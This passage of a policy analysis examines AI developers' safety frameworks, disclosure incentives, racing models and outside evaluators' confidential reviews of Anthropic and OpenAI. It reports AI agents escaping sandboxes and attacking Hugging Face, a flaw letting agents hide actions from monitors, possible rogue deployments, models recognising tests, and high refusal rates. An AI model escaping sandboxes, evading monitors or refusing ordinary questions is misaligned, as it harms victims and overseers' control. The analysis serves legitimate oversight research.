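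On the strict reading, 94 of the 252 silent changes added commitments and another 28 strengthened existing ones. Meta alone added 57 commitments in one revision. A company that tightens its policy without listing every improvement will have a high silent rate, so the rate measures how well a company explains its revisions, not how much it has weakened its policy.

Zhu sensibly advises developers to list their changes one by one, but the study provides only weak statistical support for this. Across the eight pairs, developers that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates (rank correlation −0.58), but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover. The better argument for listing changes is that readers can check a complete list against the text, which they can't do with a general description.

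### Why weakenings might be harder to see

Zhu offers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when work is so specialised that no group in an organisation sees all of it. Her example was the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. When a developer revises its framework, the people writing the changelog may describe the changes they set out to make and overlook the smaller ones that followed. This would make the changelog incomplete, but there is no obvious reason for it to omit weakenings more often than strengthenings.

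Decoupling means that an organisation keeps the structure it shows outsiders separate from what it does. Such an organisation would advertise its new safeguards and say less about the ones it had relaxed. Zhu thinks decoupling fits the gap between 70% and 52% better, but makes no claim about anyone's intentions.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than those two figures suggest. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings left out completely. Developers were more likely to mention a weakening only in general terms, without saying how it affected a particular commitment. That could be tactful wording, but it could also be a result of summarizing. A strengthening such as a new report is a single named item, while a decision to make a policy more flexible can loosen dozens of sentences at once, and a short summary will naturally describe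 the decision rather than the sentences. The comparison also rests on very few cases in some revisions, with only two strengthenings in OpenAI's and four in Anthropic's version 3.0.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI promised a new Preparedness Framework. When Zhu collected the frameworks in September, OpenAI's most recent version was still the one from April 2025, so outsiders had no new text to examine.

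OpenAI's 2025 revision gives some idea of what to look for in the next one. Zhu found that 30 changes weakened existing commitments and two strengthened them. OpenAI published a changelog with twelve numbered items, which is more than most developers offer, but it left out some important changes. The earlier version committed the company to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, while the new version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. The changelog omitted both this change and a new footnote under which a modified copy of a model below the "High" threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

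When an incident prompts a rewrite, the new framework should also be judged by whether its changes would have covered that incident. None of the models that attacked Hugging Face had a Critical rating, so tightening only the rules for Critical models would not have covered them.

### Honest limits or promises that bend

The argument over version 3.0 is about whether a company should make a promise it may not keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of that version, and Anthropic defend the change partly by arguing that the old policy created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause or adopt extremely expensive safeguards, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Anthropic's February statement about Opus 4.6 shows why this matters. When a judgement is close and subjective, even honest staff may lean towards the answer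 that lets their work continue.

Anthropic also argues that it can't say precisely what future models will need. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid" and would rather require a strong argument that a model is safe. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky emphasises how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and says the most demanding security standards aren't currently achievable.

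Critics reply that a promise is most valuable when keeping it is inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people thought this was binding, although a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this impression, and report that some of these people lost trust in the company.

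Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They now think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company won't follow. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action, while a risk report in which the company admits high risk and defends the release anyway will probably get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the new reports.

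Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. Even if they are right, the promise to pause probably did some good, because a company that doesn't want to be seen breaking its word will work harder to have its safeguards ready. Anthropic says the old policy helped push teams to do difficult work. But the same pressure can distort a company's assessment of its own models. Outsiders can't tell which effect was stronger without records of how Anthropic made its decisions.

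Since then, Anthropic has stopped parts of its training in April and again in the summer, without a rule requiring it to. These were much smaller steps than pausing the development of a model. Because they were voluntary, outsiders could not have said that Anthropic was breaking a commitment if it had carried on.

A company could make firm promises about how it will choose its safeguards without committing to particular ones. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Such a promise takes little effort to keep, doesn't become outdated when the technology changes, and is easy to check. Publishing a full list of changes with every revision would fit the same approach, since readers have more need to be told of changes when a company is freer to make them.

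### What a score can show

Several groups grade safety frameworks against a checklist. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, which Zhu considers the most thorough of these assessments. Such scores help readers compare developers at one point in time and find gaps, such as a threshold with no description of what happens when a model crosses it.

However, a score can quickly go out of date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so any grade from 2025 applies to a version it has since replaced. Two scores from different years can show that a framework has improved or declined overall, but a gain on one criterion can hide a loss on another. Stelling and colleagues noted that without changelogs, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its policy or weakening it, and they listed the changes for the two developers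 that had revised theirs during the study.

Scoring a policy or counting its changes can't show what a company does. Anthropic dropped several promises about future safeguards in version 3.0 without lowering the protections it already had. In August it tightened its sandboxes, which its policy doesn't mention. Someone grading the policy could also have given Anthropic full credit for its biological weapons classifiers during the months when they weren't running on its contractors' chats.

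## Why developers withhold evidence, and what competition adds

Developers have records that would answer many of the questions their frameworks don't, such as how often they find an open connection in a test environment or what share of incidents their monitors catch. They publish few of these figures. Some of their reasons are good, but each justifies withholding only certain kinds of evidence. Competition also gives companies reasons to withhold evidence that they are unlikely to state publicly.

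### Five reasons for secrecy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave four reasons for removing material from a public risk report: legal and contractual duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. OpenAI mentions intellectual property and safety in its Preparedness Framework. Neither company lists fear of lawsuits or the need for staff to speak freely, but both matter to any organisation that investigates its own mistakes.

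The case for keeping details from attackers is strongest before a weakness is fixed. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Publishing it before the repair would have given the method to anyone who broke into the company's systems, and perhaps to later models trained on the published description. Computer security has had this argument for decades, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that opponents of openness make similar points in AI. Security researchers often compromise by telling the maker about a flaw privately, then publishing after the maker has had time to fix it, commonly 90 days. AI developers could treat flaws in their monitors the same way.

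Rivals can also learn from published safety work how a company trains its models. A full account of how Anthropic found and repaired faulty training environments during its April freeze would help a competitor build better environments, and so more capable models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes the same worry among states, which may withhold safety research that could advance a rival's capabilities. Even a single figure, such as the share of its computing that OpenAI monitors, might let a rival estimate how much the company spends on research.

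But copying also spreads good practice. OpenAI says in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI could borrow these ideas because both companies had published them.

A company's honest account of a failure can become evidence against it. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a victim's lawyer would probably quote that concession. A company that expects this may investigate less or write less down. American law removes part of the risk, because a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. But this rule usually doesn't protect the investigation that led to the repair.

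Developers have a clear reason to withhold raw records that contain customers' data. A transcript of a coding session, for example, may contain source code from another firm that never agreed to its publication. This reason applies much less to internal safety practices, because test runs and training runs usually involve no customers.

Finally, people write differently when they expect strangers to read their messages. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let a test run continue in June made a judgement that turned out badly. If the company published their messages with their names, the next team would probably avoid recording its doubts, and investigators need records of such doubts to understand why nobody stopped a run.

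| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it doesn't justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Detection rules, unrepaired flaws, working jailbreaks | Number of incidents, flaws already repaired |
| Rivals | Training methods, total computing, designs of new tools | How the company defines an incident, results from planted faults, rules for stopping work |
| Lawsuits | Legal advice, early opinions about who was at fault | Results of routine tests, changes to written rules |
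| Customers' data | Transcripts of customers' work, identities of victims | Totals, and records of tests without customers |
| Staff candour | Names, private messages, interview notes | What the company decided, when, and on what evidence |

A low detection rate is difficult to disclose because attackers who see it learn that the monitor is worth testing. A developer could publish the figure after improving the monitor, or give a range.

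In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety and security details should stay confidential, but conclude that independent auditors need secure access to them because public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld a bad finding. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and firms that test their defences, so a good reason for keeping evidence from the public seldom justifies keeping it from all outsiders.

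### How to read silence

Economists have studied what outsiders should conclude when a company stays silent. Suppose every developer knows how well its safeguards work on a scale from 0 to 100, the scores are spread evenly, and outsiders trust a developer according to the score they expect it to have. Suppose also that a developer can hide its score but can't fake it.

If all the companies stay silent, outsiders assume an average score of 50. Any company above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent companies is 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It implies that outsiders should treat silence as bad news.

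Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the argument stops short when disclosure is costly. Say that publishing costs a company 10 points, perhaps because rivals learn something useful. A company with a score of x is left with x − 10 if it publishes. If everyone below x stays silent, outsiders give the silent companies their average, x/2. The company is indifferent when

x − 10 = x/2, so x = 20.

Every company below 20 therefore stays silent, and outsiders assume that each has a score of 10. A company at 15 would prefer to publish if publishing were free, but the cost would leave it with 5, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 20 every company below 40 stays silent. At a cost of 50 no company publishes, and outsiders learn nothing about a company's safeguards from its silence.

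Developers therefore benefit if outsiders believe that disclosure has serious drawbacks, because their silence then looks less suspicious. Outsiders can check that silence against the five reasons in the table above. If none of them covers what a company withheld, such as the number of planted faults its monitor caught, the drawbacks of publishing were probably minor and the result may well have been poor.

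Another problem, which Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, is that outsiders may not know whether a company has any evidence. Suppose publishing is free, but half of the companies have never measured their safeguards. Outsiders can't tell these companies from those that measured theirs and withheld the result. The cut-off is then about 41, so a company with a score of 30 can hide among those with nothing to publish. If only one company in ten has no measurement, the cut-off falls to about 24.

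In Dye's model, companies have evidence or lack it by chance. A real developer can choose not to look, so that it truly has nothing to disclose. Before July 2026, an outsider could not have distinguished Anthropic, which had not yet searched its old test runs for break-ins, from a company that had searched and kept quiet. A developer can therefore help outsiders a great deal by saying which records it has searched, how and when, and this reveals very little to attackers or rivals.

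These models assume that companies think carefully about what to publish, which isn't always true. For example, nearly half of the silent changes in Zhu's study added or strengthened commitments. A developer gains nothing by hiding an improvement, so poor record-keeping probably explains some of the silence.

### Whether rivals should know more about each other

A company might also argue that secrecy keeps a race from getting worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides some support with a model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

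A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When μ is larger, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams n or the enmity e between them rises.

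If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins and chooses its safety level according to its lead, Δ. It sets s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because that is just safe enough for the team in second place to gain nothing by taking more risk. A narrow lead therefore produces a dangerous winner. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
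|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill important (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill less important (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both settings, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. When teams know their own, also learning their rivals' raises the risk in the first setting and lowers it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

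The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Hiding new capabilities until deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks a pause can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

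Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only once and learn of a rival's stop after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster. But if each firm is only moderately sure that the other is rational, shortening the delay can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. The paper quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Anthropic's chief executive added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

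Developers watch each other and revise their plans, so the newer models fit their situation better. But all three papers are about what rivals know of each other's capabilities or progress. None gives a reason for a developer to hide how often its monitor fails or whether it checks its sandboxes.

The two kinds of information are hard to separate when a company wants to prove it has slowed down. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes this problem in arms control, where a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that expose too much to its rival. Inspections have to reveal more when the dangerous activity looks like harmless work. A developer that has paused a training run but continued its safety research might have to show a competitor how it uses its computers.

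### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the world's risk so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would make less difference. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its safeguards in that area, but only if:

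- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models in ordinary launch decisions, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework's three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's conduct could influence a launch without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

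In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic made some of its promises depend on competitors. The policy sets out three situations. The "highly capable" models in the table are those above the policy's AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it has a significant lead |
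| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

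None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says that if a responsible company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. If comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

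Critics can reply that developers who compare themselves with one another may all relax their safeguards together. Suppose four companies each weaken a safeguard, adding 5% to the existing risk. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk by about a fifth. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the weaker developer's helps only a little, because it could keep that promise with safeguards that are only slightly stronger.

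A company's promise to stop on its own may do little good if its rivals continue. But a company in a race is also a poor judge of whether its rivals force it to continue.

A developer that keeps its safety evidence to itself may weaken Anthropic's commitments, but the same secrecy should keep OpenAI's safeguards in place. If OpenAI can't find out how a rival protects its models, it can't confirm that the rival lacks safeguards, so it should keep its own. Anthropic, in the same position, would lack the strong evidence that would oblige it to match its competitors. It admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether a situation applies, and it hopes other developers will demonstrate their safety measures in ways that outsiders can check.

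### What rivals have shared

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment and safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The companies relaxed some external filters for each other and exchanged their results before publishing them on August 27.

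Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following their standing instructions when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful.

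A competitor is a useful tester because it has the expertise and different tests. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's scenarios covered behaviour outside OpenAI's usual priorities. But the models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their launches. Anthropic also could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company examined the other's sandboxes, monitoring or approval decisions, so the exercise provides no evidence about internal safety practices.

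Bowman and colleagues say companies publish much of their alignment testing late or never, which leaves room for blind spots. Rivals could extend the exercise to internal practices by designing faults for each other to plant and try to detect. Each company would probably think of faults the other had missed, and each could publish its own detection rate without revealing how its monitors work.

Developers can share evidence more privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Most of what they exchange stays among them, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. The agreement did not lead Anthropic to search its test runs before the summer of 2026, even though OpenAI staff had seen agents escape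 their sandboxes in May. Either the warning never went through the Forum or Anthropic did not act on it.

### How far one disclosure led to the next

When OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it had little to gain from staying silent. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier and had its own records of the attack. Outsiders already knew that evidence existed, so they would not have taken OpenAI's silence to mean that it had nothing to report.

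Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose, because the victims it had contacted by the time it published its first three break-ins had noticed nothing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says only that Anthropic's discovery came after OpenAI's disclosure. But Anthropic began looking for the same kind of failure within two days of OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement very probably prompted the search. The announcement explains less about why Anthropic then published what it found, though it may have made publishing easier, because Anthropic was no longer the only company with such a failure to report.

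The disclosures that followed had other causes. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident on August 4 from a test it had run itself. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, so an outside reviewer contributed more to that discovery than a competitor did. OpenAI's own monitors caught the September escape from one of its training runs. OpenAI also told reporters in August that its new safety measures were not just a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that OpenAI described them as part of a general tightening as models became more capable.

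There is good evidence that one developer's disclosure led a competitor to search its own old test runs, but only in a single case. Even so, that case changed what outsiders can reasonably ask. Anthropic has shown that a developer can do such a search within days and publish how many runs it covered. A competitor that hasn't said whether it has done the same can no longer claim that the question is new or that answering it would take too much work.

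### Confidential review in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have dealt with some of the same obstacles by letting companies share their failures in private. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and rate how well it operates. INPO keeps the ratings confidential but tells chief executives how their plants compare with others. The industry's insurer has also used the ratings in setting premiums.

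Over the next two decades, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and plants ran for more of the year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners earned more when their plants ran reliably. Private pressure sometimes failed without the regulator's help. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years when the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. INPO then helped push out the utility's top managers.

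The public saw very little of this. A campaign group sued for reports that INPO had given the regulator, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. People living near a plant therefore could not find out how the industry's own inspectors had judged it.

The aviation industry found a way to publish more of its safety evidence. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

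In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details, sends out warnings and publishes many of the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver gives staff a reason to report, and the public can still read what happened, though not which airline was involved.

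The system has exposed many specific hazards, such as confusing procedures. It can't show how common they are, because people choose whether to report them. Its effect on accidents is also hard to isolate, because airlines began installing devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground at about the time the system started.

A similar system for AI might have helped in May 2026. If someone at OpenAI had been able to file an anonymous report that agents were using a shared service to reach the internet, Anthropic could have checked its own sandboxes two months earlier. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where many airlines fly the same types of aircraft. Only a few companies run AI agents at this scale, so readers could often guess where a report came from. Whoever ran the system would have to remove more detail than NASA does, or hold reports back until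 the developer had fixed the problem. The system would also need a regulator behind it, since INPO and the airlines each worked alongside a government agency that could inspect them and stop their operations.

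## Reviews by outsiders with confidential access

INPO sent its inspectors into nuclear plants, but outside evaluators of AI models have mostly had only the access that customers have. In 2025 and 2026 a few of them, above all METR, got a closer look at Anthropic and OpenAI. They learned much more than the public could, but the companies decided what the evaluators could see and often what they could publish.

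### What access adds

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch agents that try to leave their sandbox. Someone who can only send prompts to the model can't check this. A reviewer who has the company's written argument can check its reasoning, and one who also has the unpublished evidence can check whether the argument describes it accurately. To find out whether the monitors work, a reviewer needs access to them and has to try to get something past them. Talking to the people who handle the alerts also helps, because they may know, for example, that nobody reads the alerts at weekends.

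In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work on a developer's premises, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues think this can be safer than sending sensitive material to an evaluator, because the evaluators work under the developer's security controls. Evaluators can also follow up a surprising result by asking the staff who built the system, instead of negotiating for more documents. If they already know the systems when an incident happens, they can start investigating sooner.

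Giving evaluators confidential access takes up staff time and carries risks for the company. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task or find something embarrassing. CNA reports that developers worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts.

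### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first review of this kind covered a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again saw the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak. It trusted the alignment tests less than Anthropic did, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and because METR knew of minor misconduct that the tests had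 missed. METR suspected there was more misconduct to find. The January break-in by an early version of the model, which came to light in August, suggests that this suspicion was right.

In May, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic argued in the section that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get accurate answers to questions like these. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

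METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had concentrated on the point at which a model could automate research completely. METR said a model could be dangerous earlier, if it made AI research much faster while people still did part of the work.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 had found no such ability, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. These are good reasons to think the risk was low in May, but they don't show that Anthropic had good reasons to think so in February, when the model had just come out. If Anthropic used a similar survey to clear a more capable model, its conclusion could be wrong and the report would look much the same.

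METR recommended a larger survey with better framing and more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also wrote an updated review assessing the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, but advised readers to use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct the faults a reviewer found and the public would see only the approval. By the autumn, Anthropic was publishing estimates of how much faster its models were improving, which are more useful than a small survey. It is unclear whether METR's advice prompted this.

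METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. The section still relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. Outsiders can therefore find a report without redactions as hard to check as a heavily redacted one.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined how each company used AI internally between February 16 and March 16, rather than examining one model around the time of its launch. It asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and to unpublished information about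 how it used and monitored AI.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the agents' abilities in this area to grow substantially within months. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) said its access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up before the July attack somewhat resembles what METR had described.

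The companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented. But each company could redact or anonymise its own unpublished information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Any company could also leave quietly at any time before it approved the release of its information. The four named companies all stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left because it disliked METR's draft. The option to leave quietly probably persuaded cautious companies to take part, but it also gave METR a reason to avoid upsetting them.

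METR was unusually open about its need for good working relationships with the companies, which it said had influenced both the design of the process and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting such claims is ordinary editing, but if METR was less strict with favourable ones, the published report makes the companies look somewhat better than the evidence did.

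### Working inside the company

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the project, which Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. Both reviews found vulnerabilities the companies had not known about.

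OpenAI gave the two researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

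In a short return visit, the two organisations could establish whether OpenAI's unverified patches work, since they already know how to exploit each flaw. Evaluators would benefit from including such a visit in the original agreement, before the company knows what they will find.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face incident that summer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could not query the main model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Most of these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was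 often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The investigators found that all or nearly all of the attacking agents had started on ExploitGym tasks, and that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people. The ExploitGym finding can rest on fairly simple records of what each agent was working on. Unreliable AI readers could distort the finding about detection more, because judging whether an agent meant to hide requires interpreting its written reasoning.

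A reviewer's right to publish can vary between projects, even at the same company. OpenAI had no veto over METR's May report on the four companies. But in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each METR publication to judge how independent it is.

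### Employee-level access at Anthropic, narrower projects at OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman said OpenAI would provide "employee-like access".

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

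According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

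OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses the internal activity of models. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Arrangement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
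| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
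| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training; six weeks | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents; pre-approved researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

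Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are more useful than a general verdict on whether the models are safe, because each could turn out to be false.

However, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it can verify it from the logs. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also makes interviews less useful when Apollo lacks good access to records.

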